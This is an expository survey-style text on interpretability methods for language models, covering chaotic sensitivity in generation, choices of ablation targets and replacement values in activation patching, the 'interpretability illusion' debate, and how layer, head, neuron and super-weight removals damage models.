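Generation has no fixed number of steps, so small errors have more time to grow there. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the prompt's vectors and generated text with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. In about 90% of cases, the original and disturbed runs began with the same tokens. The distance between their activations sometimes shrank during this phase, which gave a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

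Jaca and colleagues describe this as a signature of chaos. It shows that the text is sensitive to small disturbances, but the exponential growth that defines chaos is missing. Exponential curves generally fitted the distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not allow a robust overall exponent, so they count the tokens until the first difference instead. A near-tie between two tokens would be enough to produce the pattern. If the two best logits are 2.000 and 1.999, a disturbance that raises the second by 0.002 relative to the first changes the choice, even if the disturbance had not been growing. Rounding may also have affected when the first difference appeared, since the disturbances were about as small as the rounding steps of the model's 16-bit arithmetic.

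In another experiment, they limited how many tokens back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the disturbance could not reach later text, and the runs never separated. With very short windows, the runs separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they often stayed together permanently, because identical new tokens filled the window before the disturbance had changed any of them. With long windows, the runs separated, but later than with very short ones. Attention therefore carries a disturbance forward in the text, and a stretch of identical text can remove it.

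Jones obtained proper exponents by changing how the model generates. The model averages the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and this "soft token" becomes its next input in place of a single chosen token. If "it" has a probability of 60% and "there" has 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "it" plus 0.4 times the vector for "there". Small differences in probability therefore always affect the next step. The prompt stays fixed and each soft token replaces the previous one, so the input never contains more than one soft token. Jones points out that ordinary generation, in which the text grows, is a different system and that these results do not transfer to it directly.

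In this artificial loop, chaos is common. Jones varied the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream in a middle layer. In one scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 30% of about 262,000 combinations were chaotic, and most of the others settled into a repeating text. When Jones extended a sample of the chaotic runs to 100,000 steps, about a quarter of them also settled down. Without steering, eleven of fourteen models were chaotic at some temperatures. Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than a hundred times larger than the smallest Qwen, was also chaotic with steering.

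Chaos made these loops hard to reproduce. Jones ran 384 of them twice, changing only which other requests the processor handled at the same time, which alters the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. The text changed in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of the 192 periodic ones. Chaos in the activations does not always change the text. In one chaotic loop, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps, while the exact probabilities never repeated.

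Chaos also doesn't seem to make a model less capable. In one of Jones's tests, ordinary answers were less accurate for prompts that produced chaotic loops, but the difference disappeared after controlling for problem difficulty. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent for ordinary generated text as still unmeasured.

### Chaotic systems with separate parts, and the reverse

Even if later measurements find a clearly positive exponent in ordinary generation, the network could still have separable parts. Consider two logistic maps, one for x and one for y, that run side by side with no connection between them. The pair is chaotic, with an exponent of 0.69, the same as a single map. A change of 0.001 in x soon makes every later value of x different, but it doesn't change y at all. Setting x to zero doesn't change y either, so the pair is perfectly decomposable even though it is chaotic.

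The Lyapunov exponent depends on how much the Jacobian stretches a disturbance, whereas decomposability depends on where in this table the large numbers are. For the two maps, every number that links x to y is zero, as in Simon's table of a building with perfectly insulated rooms. The exponent alone can't show this, so a researcher also has to check which components a disturbance reaches.

Jones's work includes a similar pair made from a real language model. Two copies of the soft-token loop run together, and each reads a mixture of its own output and the other's, in proportions 1 − c to c. When c is 0, the copies are independent and both are chaotic. A small difference between them grows or shrinks at a rate of about Λ + ln(1 − 2c) per step, where Λ is the exponent of a single loop. For a loop with an exponent of 0.437, the difference should shrink once c exceeds 0.177. Many pairs stopped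 being chaotic and settled into a joint cycle even below the predicted thresholds. Connecting the copies often made them less sensitive to small disturbances, the opposite of what we would expect if chaos were a sign of entanglement.

Chaos matters when parts are nearly but not completely separate. Suppose a link between the two logistic maps passes a millionth of any change in x on to y. The effect on y is negligible at first, but it doubles at each step and reaches order 1 after about 20 steps. So in a chaotic system, a weak link is a reliable boundary only for a short time. A single run of a transformer may have too few steps for this much growth. If a disturbance of a millionth grew by a factor of 1.05 per layer, it would reach about four millionths after 30 layers, and with a factor of 1.3 it would reach about 0.003. Generating text can take thousands of steps, so the concern is more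 serious there.

The reverse case is a system without chaos in which everything depends on everything else. A parity function takes a list of ones and zeros and gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. If the function first rounds its inputs, changing a 1 to 0.999 has no effect, so small disturbances die out immediately. But the output depends on every input. If the inputs are random, someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the output. For the inputs 1, 0, 1 the output is 0. Replacing either 1 with 0 raises the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but replacing both leaves the output at 0.

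Parity is not proof of holism either. A chain of simple switches can compute it, with each switch reversing a running answer whenever its input is 1, and we can understand the chain one switch at a time. The computation therefore has separate parts, even though the inputs do not have separate effects.

### Disturbing a value and removing a component

A Lyapunov exponent also describes only disturbances so small that their effect is proportional to their size, whereas an ablation can remove a large part of what the later layers receive. The formula 4x(1 − x) shows how different their effects can be. At x = 0.5 the slope is zero, so a tiny change in x has almost no effect, but setting x to zero lowers the result from 1 to 0. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so a tiny change in x changes the result by about four times as much, but setting x to zero leaves the result at 0.

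A disturbance also happens only once, and the system then continues under the same rules. An ablation normally applies at every token, so it changes the rules, and the new system has its own exponent. Jones gives an extreme example. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and the output, and Jones proves that its soft-token loop therefore could not be chaotic if the transformer between them passed its input through unchanged. Removing the network's layers would also remove the chaos, and nobody could have predicted this from the intact loop's exponent.

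A high or low exponent doesn't predict how much damage removing a particular component will do, so researchers have to remove it and measure the damage.

### Measuring ablations on fixed text

The sensitivity of generated text affects how researchers should measure an ablation's effect. Suppose an intact model gives "Rome" a probability of 51% and "Italy" 49%, and an ablation reverses the two numbers. Each probability has changed by only two percentage points, but with greedy decoding the ablated model writes "Italy", and every later token continues a different sentence. A researcher who compared the two finished texts would attribute all of these differences to the component, though most of them come from one changed word.

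The remedy is to give both models the same prerecorded text, so that neither model's predictions affect its later input. At each position, the researcher compares the models' logits or the probabilities they give to the next recorded token. Perplexity on a fixed text is already measured this way.

Jones had Qwen2.5-7B solve 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8, using Soft Thinking, a published method in which a model reasons with soft tokens. The change in batch size altered 21% of the answers. When both runs received the same soft tokens, recorded from a reference run, only 6% changed. With ordinary greedy decoding, 2.3% changed without any such control, and the answers were far more accurate. Two different texts can reach the same answer, so the final answer is a more robust measure than the wording that leads to it.

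Testing on fixed text hides errors that would accumulate over a long answer, because the damaged model always continues from the recorded tokens instead of its own mistakes. To learn whether the model can still finish a task, researchers have to let it write freely and score the result. They also need to compare the intact model with itself after a trivial disturbance, such as a different batch size. If the trivial disturbance changes 5% of the answers and an ablation changes 6%, the removed component may have had almost nothing to do with the task.

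## Choosing which part to remove and what to put in its place

Before an ablation, a researcher has to decide which part of the network to remove and what value to put in its place. Published experiments differ on both, and a poor choice can make a separable network look inseparable or a harmless removal look severely damaging.

### Where to cut

Whole layers are the quickest to test because a model has few of them. But a layer does many things at once, and the damage from removing it doesn't show which of them mattered. Attention heads are smaller, and only they carry information from one token position to another, so a head is the natural part to remove when testing whether something moves information about a name to the end of the sentence. Neurons are smaller still, and the smallest part that can be removed is a single weight.

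A part can also be a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons or of entries in the stream, such as "neuron 1 plus neuron 2". Removing it takes out the portion of the activations along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A direction can capture a function spread across many neurons, but researchers have to find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a direction until swapping the value along it between two prompts changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

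Sparse autoencoders need no such hypothesis. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers treat each direction on the list as a "feature" that they can remove. The rewriting is imperfect, so it disturbs the model even before anyone removes a feature. (Other methods learn pieces of weight matrices instead.)

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts, such as the entire stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones. Their last step is path patching, which changes a connection instead of a component. In the earlier diagram with A, B and C, it would change what B receives from A while C still receives A's original value. This shows whether B passes A's information on to the output or strengthens or cancels what A sends there directly.

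### Cuts that do not match the functions

Suppose a network tracks the sentiment *s* of a text and its formality *f* with two neurons. One holds *s* + *f* and the other holds *s* − *f*, so if *s* is 6 and *f* is 2, they hold 8 and 4. Later layers recover *s* as half the sum of these values and *f* as half their difference.

Zeroing the first neuron changes the activations from 8 and 4 to 0 and 4. The later layers then read sentiment (s) as 2 instead of 6, and formality (f) as −2 instead of 2. Zeroing only the second neuron leaves 8 and 0, and the later layers read both quantities as 4, which is also wrong. Removing the direction "neuron 1 plus neuron 2" subtracts 6 from each neuron and leaves 2 and −2. The later layers then read s as 0 and f as 2, so this removes sentiment without changing formality. A researcher who can remove only neurons would wrongly conclude that the two are inseparable.

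The opposite mismatch occurs when one function is spread over several parts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to look for where GPT-2 small represents which of the two names in a Mary and John sentence came first. They counted how often a swap changed the model's answer as predicted. In the ninth of the model's 12 layers, swapping along a direction in the complete attention output worked about 48% of the time, but doing so in any single head worked 0% of the time. Combining the two heads that mattered most still gave a success rate below 20%. In the next layer, up to 11 of the 12 heads were needed to carry the name itself about as well as the whole layer did.

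A head that scores 0% may still contribute, because a swap can shift the logits without changing the answer. Someone who tested these heads one at a time and looked only at the answers would have missed the function.

### Six replacements for one neuron

A transformer needs a value for each component's output, so every ablation must replace the output with some value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the prompt we are testing and 3 on prompts of the opposite kind. The two kinds are equally common, so its average activation is 4. The neuron adds twice its activation to the logit of some word, so it contributes 10 on our prompt.

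| Replacement | New value | Change in the logit | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Everything the neuron adds, including what it adds on all prompts |
| Mean | 4 | −2 | How this prompt differs from the average one |
| Resampled value (from a random prompt) | 5 or 3 | 0 or −4 | The same difference on average, but using values that really occur |
| Value from a matched prompt | 3 | −4 | The difference between the two kinds of prompt |
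| Noise | 5 plus a random number | Random, 0 on average | Sensitivity to a disturbance of that size |
| Optimal constant | 4 | −2 | The least damage that any fixed value can do |

Setting the neuron to zero removes 10, but the neuron adds 6 of that on both kinds of prompt. The remaining 4 is the relevant number if the claim is that the neuron distinguishes the two kinds.

**Zero** is simple as a replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that neurons specialised for a task rarely rest at zero. Zero is easier to defend for weights. When Roll and colleagues replaced weights with the overall mean instead of zero, the results hardly changed, because that mean was tiny compared with the weights they removed.

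**The mean** depends on which prompts we average over. If we used only prompts like ours, the mean would be 5 and the neuron would appear to do nothing. The mean can also be a value that never occurs. If a neuron is always either 0 or 10, its mean of 5 may be a more unusual input to the later layers than either value. Resampling avoids this problem for a single neuron but adds more random variation.

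**Matched prompts** allow the most specific questions, but they reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that only registers that the answer is a country. Small changes to the pair can also affect the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) mostly missed the three main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small when they altered only the second "John" in a sentence, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they instead altered the two names in the opening clause.

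Some behaviours also have no obvious matched prompt. A researcher can easily replace one landmark with another, but would struggle to choose a counterpart for an ordinary paragraph.

**The optimal constant** comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They ask how well the model could have done without the component, and choose the fixed value that keeps its output closest to the intact model's:

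a* = the constant *a* that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to *a*, intact output)

Here L measures the difference between two outputs, and the average is over prompts for the task. There is no formula for *a**, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent, the kind of procedure used to train networks.

They justify this choice by arguing that a replacement does damage in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed value can make the model treat one prompt as another, or it can conflict with the outputs of other components and produce a state that never occurred in training. All replacements that ignore the prompt delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

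The optimal constant does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the prompt. Resampling picks a constant at random each time, so its average damage can't be lower than the damage from the optimal constant. This guarantee does not extend to matched prompts, because their values depend on the original prompt.

Li and Janson compared the optimal constant with zero, the mean, resampling and matched prompts as replacements for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. This suggests that most of the damage researchers usually report for single components comes from the inserted value. The optimal constant's ranking of the components also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.59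 for zero.

This method can miss damage when the right answer is always the same, because the constant can supply that answer. If every prompt in the task were of our kind, for example, the best constant for the neuron would be 5 and we would measure no damage. The prompts therefore need to vary, and it is safer to test the constant on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

### How much the replacement matters

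Several comparisons from 2026 suggest that the choice of replacement changes the size of an effect more than it changes which parts matter most. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall whether its output was replaced with zeros, the mean or values from another prompt, though the sizes of the effects differed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that its method had identified as important for school mathematics. The score fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

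Finer rankings vary more with the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by removing them one at a time, then checked how well the ranking picked out a known set of backup heads. The ranking scored 0.60 when zeros replaced the heads and 0.75 when mean values did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice matters most when researchers replace nearly everything and keep only a few parts. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model kept its prediction under this test in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. Removing those few parts instead gave results that varied by only seven points.

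### Breaking a working run and restoring a broken one

The ablations described so far disturb a model running on a normal prompt. Patching can also work in the other direction. A researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores one component's value from the normal run, and checks whether the original answer returns. This shows whether restoring the component is enough to bring the behaviour back, whereas disturbing a normal run shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

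Corrupting parts of a working run and restoring parts of a corrupted one can give very different lists of important parts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. In a working run, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so all four are on the list. If we start from two random words and restore one thing at a time, only restoring the neuron brings back "Prize". Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing.

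Restoring the neuron alone works because its restored value already reflects everything that earlier components did on the original prompt. Restoration therefore tends to favour late components. It works better than removal when two parts can each do the job alone, because restoring either one is enough, while removing only one changes nothing.

Restoration also requires corrupting the prompt first. A common method is to add random noise to the vectors of the key words, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, noise made factual recall appear concentrated in the MLP layers around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words, which produced no clear peak.

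Zhang and Nanda argue that noise disrupts how the network processes a prompt, as well as removing information from it. On intact Mary and John sentences, the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names were swapped, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When noise was added, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference between the names in the swapped prompts, but only about half of it in the noisy ones.

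Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, a model can still recover the right answer, leaving nothing to restore.

### Damage from states the network never meets

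The main error in ablation experiments is to mistake a reaction to a strange input for the loss of a function. Suppose a later neuron does nothing when our neuron's value is at least 1, but subtracts 6 from the logit when that value is 0. On real text our neuron's value is always 3 or 5, so the later neuron never acts. If we set our neuron to 0, the logit falls by 16 instead of 10, and the extra 6 has nothing to do with what our neuron does for the model. Using the mean or the swap still lowers the logit by 2 and 4 respectively, because neither takes our neuron below 3.

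Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even values copied from real prompts can combine into states that no prompt produces. Suppose the activations for some class of prompts fill a disc of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. With enough swaps, some combination will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained models for sparse autoencoders, a form of DAS, and patches that add the average difference between two groups of prompts. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

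An unusual internal state is not always a problem. If it is unusual only in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero, that layer's output is unchanged. Whether the deviation matters also depends on the claim being tested, since it can be harmless for a claim about the model's final answer but invalidate one about an intermediate step.

The strange state is harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive on real prompts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which four numbers feed three units, and a positive total from the units means class A. The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now classifies this activation as A, which is the result a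 researcher looking for the "A direction" would hope for, but the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive for all four original activations.

The same patch leaves a hidden fault. In an extended version of the network, the surrounding context adds a number to the score for a third class, C. Without the patch, no context value below 1 could make the network answer C, but with it a value of 0.8 does. A researcher who tested only lower values would miss the fault.

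Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS for altered activations that differ from natural ones with the same meaning. On artificial data, the distance between the altered and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and directions that produced smaller deviations also worked better on unfamiliar classes. But they acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful deviations from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this gap by scoring detection methods on test cases in which the harmful interventions are known.

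Even a natural-looking replacement does not isolate a component completely. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching effect also includes interactions with the current state of other components. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched values, which is another reason to prefer matched prompts that differ as little as possible.

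### The dispute over patched directions

Directions found by training carry an additional risk, because the training searches for any direction that produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant, and only the third contributes to the output.

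Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). Of those two units, only the first differs between the inputs, and the patch spreads that difference over both. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

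Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the order of the two names among the 3,072 neurons of the ninth MLP layer. Since the layer writes only 768 numbers to the stream, at least three quarters of the dimensions in this space have no effect on anything later. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they patched along only the part of the direction that reaches the output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in the layer had a slightly negative effect, −8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with 141% before and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

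Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include such directions too. By their calculation, even the third unit of the copying network, which does the copying, fails the check, because the part of it that affects the output produces 1.8 instead of 5. Keeping only that part shortens the direction, and they got 1.8 by leaving it shortened. At full length, as Makelov and colleagues define a patch, the output is (0 × 1) + (2 × 1.6) + 1.8 = 5. But the direction that combines the first two units also gives 5, so the check doesn't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

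The objections to the GPT-2 experiment are more serious. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the patch in the stream. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and add that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean only a drop in probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task in such circuits, and that three components with effects of this size would reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and never testing it on others.

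The disagreement about the word "illusion" seems less important than the result for the whole layer. If swapping all of a layer's neurons doesn't change the answer as expected, finding a direction inside the layer that does change it can't show that the layer normally carries the information. Some of the disagreement may also have been about presentation. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which still has "illusion" in its title.

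A poor choice of which part to remove can make a network look either less or more separable than it is. Removing neurons that serve several functions makes it look less separable, while a direction that exploits a dormant pathway can make it look more separable by suggesting a distinct part that the network never uses.

### What to report

An ablation result is hard to interpret without the following details:

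- the part, the layer, and the token positions at which the replacement applies
- how the researchers found the part, and whether they tested it on prompts that they had not used to find it
- the replacement value and, for a mean, a resampled value or an optimal constant, the set of prompts behind it
- for matched prompts, exactly what differs between them and what stays the same
- whether the experiment broke a working run or restored a broken one
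- the result under at least one other replacement
- the result for random parts of the same size
- how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, compared with the distance between natural samples
- for a direction, the effect of patching the whole component, and the effect that remains without the part of the direction that later weights ignore
- whether the result holds in other contexts, since a pathway that is silent in one may be active in another

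## Measuring the damage from removing one part

After choosing a part and a replacement, a researcher runs the altered network on a fixed text and compares its predictions with the intact network's. Repeating this for every part of one kind, such as every layer, shows how much damage each removal does. In language models, most removals do little damage, but a few do an enormous amount. The network can therefore seem robust or fragile depending on which part is removed.

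The measure also affects how large the damage appears. Suppose the intact model gives the right word a probability of 90%, and the altered model gives it 40% and spreads the rest thinly over many other words. The right word is still the most probable, so a count of changed predictions shows no damage, but the perplexity on that word rises from 1.1 to 2.5. In a near-tie like the one between "Rome" and "Italy", a small shift can change the prediction but hardly affects the perplexity.

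A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares all the probabilities at once:

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here the *p*s are the intact model's probabilities and the *q*s are the altered model's. The result is zero if the two sets are identical. If the intact model gives two words 90% and 10% and the altered model gives them 50% each, the result is 0.37.

### Deleting whole layers

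The first experiments of this kind used image classifiers. In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted single layers from trained residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. The networks kept working, even when they had not been trained with random layer removal. Networks without a running total failed when a layer was deleted.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the layer-deletion experiment on a transformer, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer exceptionally important in image networks.

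Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using five families of language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either deleted a layer, by setting its output to zero, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token without retraining. This range can't include every layer, because deleting or moving the first one was catastrophic in every model. The last few layers were also sensitive, but the middle ones tolerated both changes well.

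Whether 72–95% agreement counts as little damage depends on the purpose. If an altered model agrees with the intact one at 95% of positions, and the disagreements are independent, it would reproduce a 20-token sentence 36% of the time. At 72% agreement, it would do so about once in 700 attempts. A model can therefore keep most of its ability to predict text and still write something different from the intact model almost every time.

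The first layer seems to be a special case because of its position. Lad and colleagues think of it as an extension of the table in which the model looks up each token's starting vector. The layer converts that vector into the form that all later layers need, so without it they have no usable information about the current token. When the first layer was deleted, the models spread their probabilities over a great many words instead of concentrating them on one, which fits this explanation.

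### Why a network can lose a layer

The difference between the two kinds of image network shows what protects most layers. Imagine a plain network that processes a rectangle. Its first layer computes the width and height, 3 and 4. The second replaces these with the area and perimeter, 12 and 14, which the third layer uses. If we delete the second layer, the third receives 3 as the area and 4 as the perimeter, so its output is wrong.

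In a residual network, the second layer adds the area and perimeter to the stream without erasing the width and height, so the stream goes from (3, 4, 0, 0) to (3, 4, 12, 14). If we delete the second layer, the later layers still receive the width and height in the usual places, and only computations that use the area or perimeter fail.

The shared stream also explains why Lad and colleagues found that swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Suppose the stream is a single number, 10. Layer A adds 2, and layer B adds a tenth of whatever it receives. The result is 13.2 in the normal order, 13 in the reverse order, and 11 without A. Swapping the layers changes only the small part of B's output that depends on A, while deleting A also removes A's own contribution. Swaps therefore give a rough measure of how strongly two layers depend on each other, and testing for near-decomposability,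 Simon's idea, requires such a measure.

Layers might also be dispensable because several of them do the same job. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested this on Llama 2, a family of Meta models, and on BERT, an older Google model. They compare the middle layers to a line of painters who pass a canvas along, each adding a few strokes or none. In their experiments they took a block of middle layers and changed how the model ran it, without adjusting any weights in Llama 2:

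- They skipped the block.
- They replaced every layer in it with a copy of the model's central layer.
- They ran its layers in reverse or random order.
- They gave all its layers the same input and averaged the results, either once or in a loop of three rounds.

Copying the central layer did by far the most damage, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. Skipping the block did less damage, averaging the layers did less than that, and running them in reverse order did less still. The random order and the three-round loop did the least. The middle layers are not duplicates, because copying one of them would then have been harmless. They seem to do different work in a common format, so each can still be useful when it runs at the wrong point.

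This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to describe layers separately, but it doesn't show that they have separate functions. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell faster than performance on tests of common sense. Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning depends more on the order of the layers. Another possible reason is that a mathematical solution takes many tokens and one mistake can ruin it, so mathematics would suffer most even if the damage were spread evenly. To rule this out, researchers would need a double dissociation, in which removing one group of layers harms mathematics more than common sense and removing another group does the opposite.

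### Heads and neurons

Removing smaller parts usually does even less damage. In 2019 Michel, Levy and Neubig found that they could remove many attention heads from trained transformers, including a translation model, without a significant loss in performance. They could reduce some layers to a single head. Morcos and Barrett's experiments on image classifiers showed that "cat neurons" were no more important than others. They also showed that networks that had memorised their training images lost accuracy after fewer neurons were removed than networks that had learned to classify new images. Tolerance of removal therefore depends partly on what a network has learned, so the same architecture can be robust or fragile.

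Removing randomly chosen neurons from recent language models gives similar results. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed random sets of MLP neurons from three small models and repeated each test 100 times. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing 10 neurons raised the average perplexity from 13.470 to 13.471, and removing 100 raised it to 13.8.

### Super weights

There are exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that zeroing a single well-chosen weight, out of billions, can leave a model unable to write sensible text. They call this kind of weight a super weight.

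Super weights sit near the end of an MLP layer, in a matrix named down_proj. This matrix holds the neurons' output vectors, so each of its weights connects one neuron to one entry of the residual stream. The damage follows a short path:

1. On its way through the network, some token produces a very large activation in one neuron.
2. The super weight multiplies this activation and writes the result to one entry of the stream. If the activation were 500 and the weight 2, for example, the entry would receive 1,000, while most of its neighbours might be close to 1.
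3. Because later layers only add to the stream, the huge value stays there and affects all of them.
4. Zeroing the weight removes the value, and every later layer receives a stream unlike any it met in training.

Other researchers had already noticed the huge values but did not know where they came from. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) named them massive activations and found that they occur at fixed places and stay almost constant whatever the input.

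Yu and colleagues tested whether removing a super weight harms the model by eliminating the massive activation. They removed the weight but restored the activation by hand, and the model regained less than half of the accuracy it had lost. Losing the activation therefore causes an important part of the damage, but the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested how general the effect is. They zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models and, in five others that had no list, the two largest weights they could find in the down_proj matrices. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25%.

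| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 listed | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 listed | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 listed | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 listed | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 listed | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
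| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The collapse occurred in all five models with listed weights and in none of the others. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that removing super weights does not damage every language model in this way. The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the weights in the two groups were chosen differently. Yu and colleagues found the listed weights by looking for spikes in activation during a run. In the other models, the experiment removed the largest weights, which may not cause spikes if they belong to neurons that are seldom active. The safer conclusion is that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Qwen2.5-1.5B could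 lose its largest weights without harm, even though they were bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

The spikes are consistent across texts. When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random passages from Wikipedia, nine weights were among those behind the largest spikes every time. No other weight was among them in more than 63% of the passages.

### Critical neurons

Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model. They added random noise to the vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked all neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set neurons to zero, starting with the highest-ranked and adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 neurons.

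Their main example uses a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. The prompt is "What is the capital of France?" With the most critical neuron removed, the model still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.74. Removing a second neuron reduces this to 0.46, though "Paris" remains the most probable token. Removing a third reduces it to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens are then more probable.

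The jump remains when we convert each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so it is not an artefact of how softmax turns logits into probabilities. If the other logits stay fixed, the log-odds change by the same amount as the logit. The log-odds of "Paris" go from 1.0 to −0.2 and then to −12.2, so removing the third neuron has ten times the effect of removing the second.

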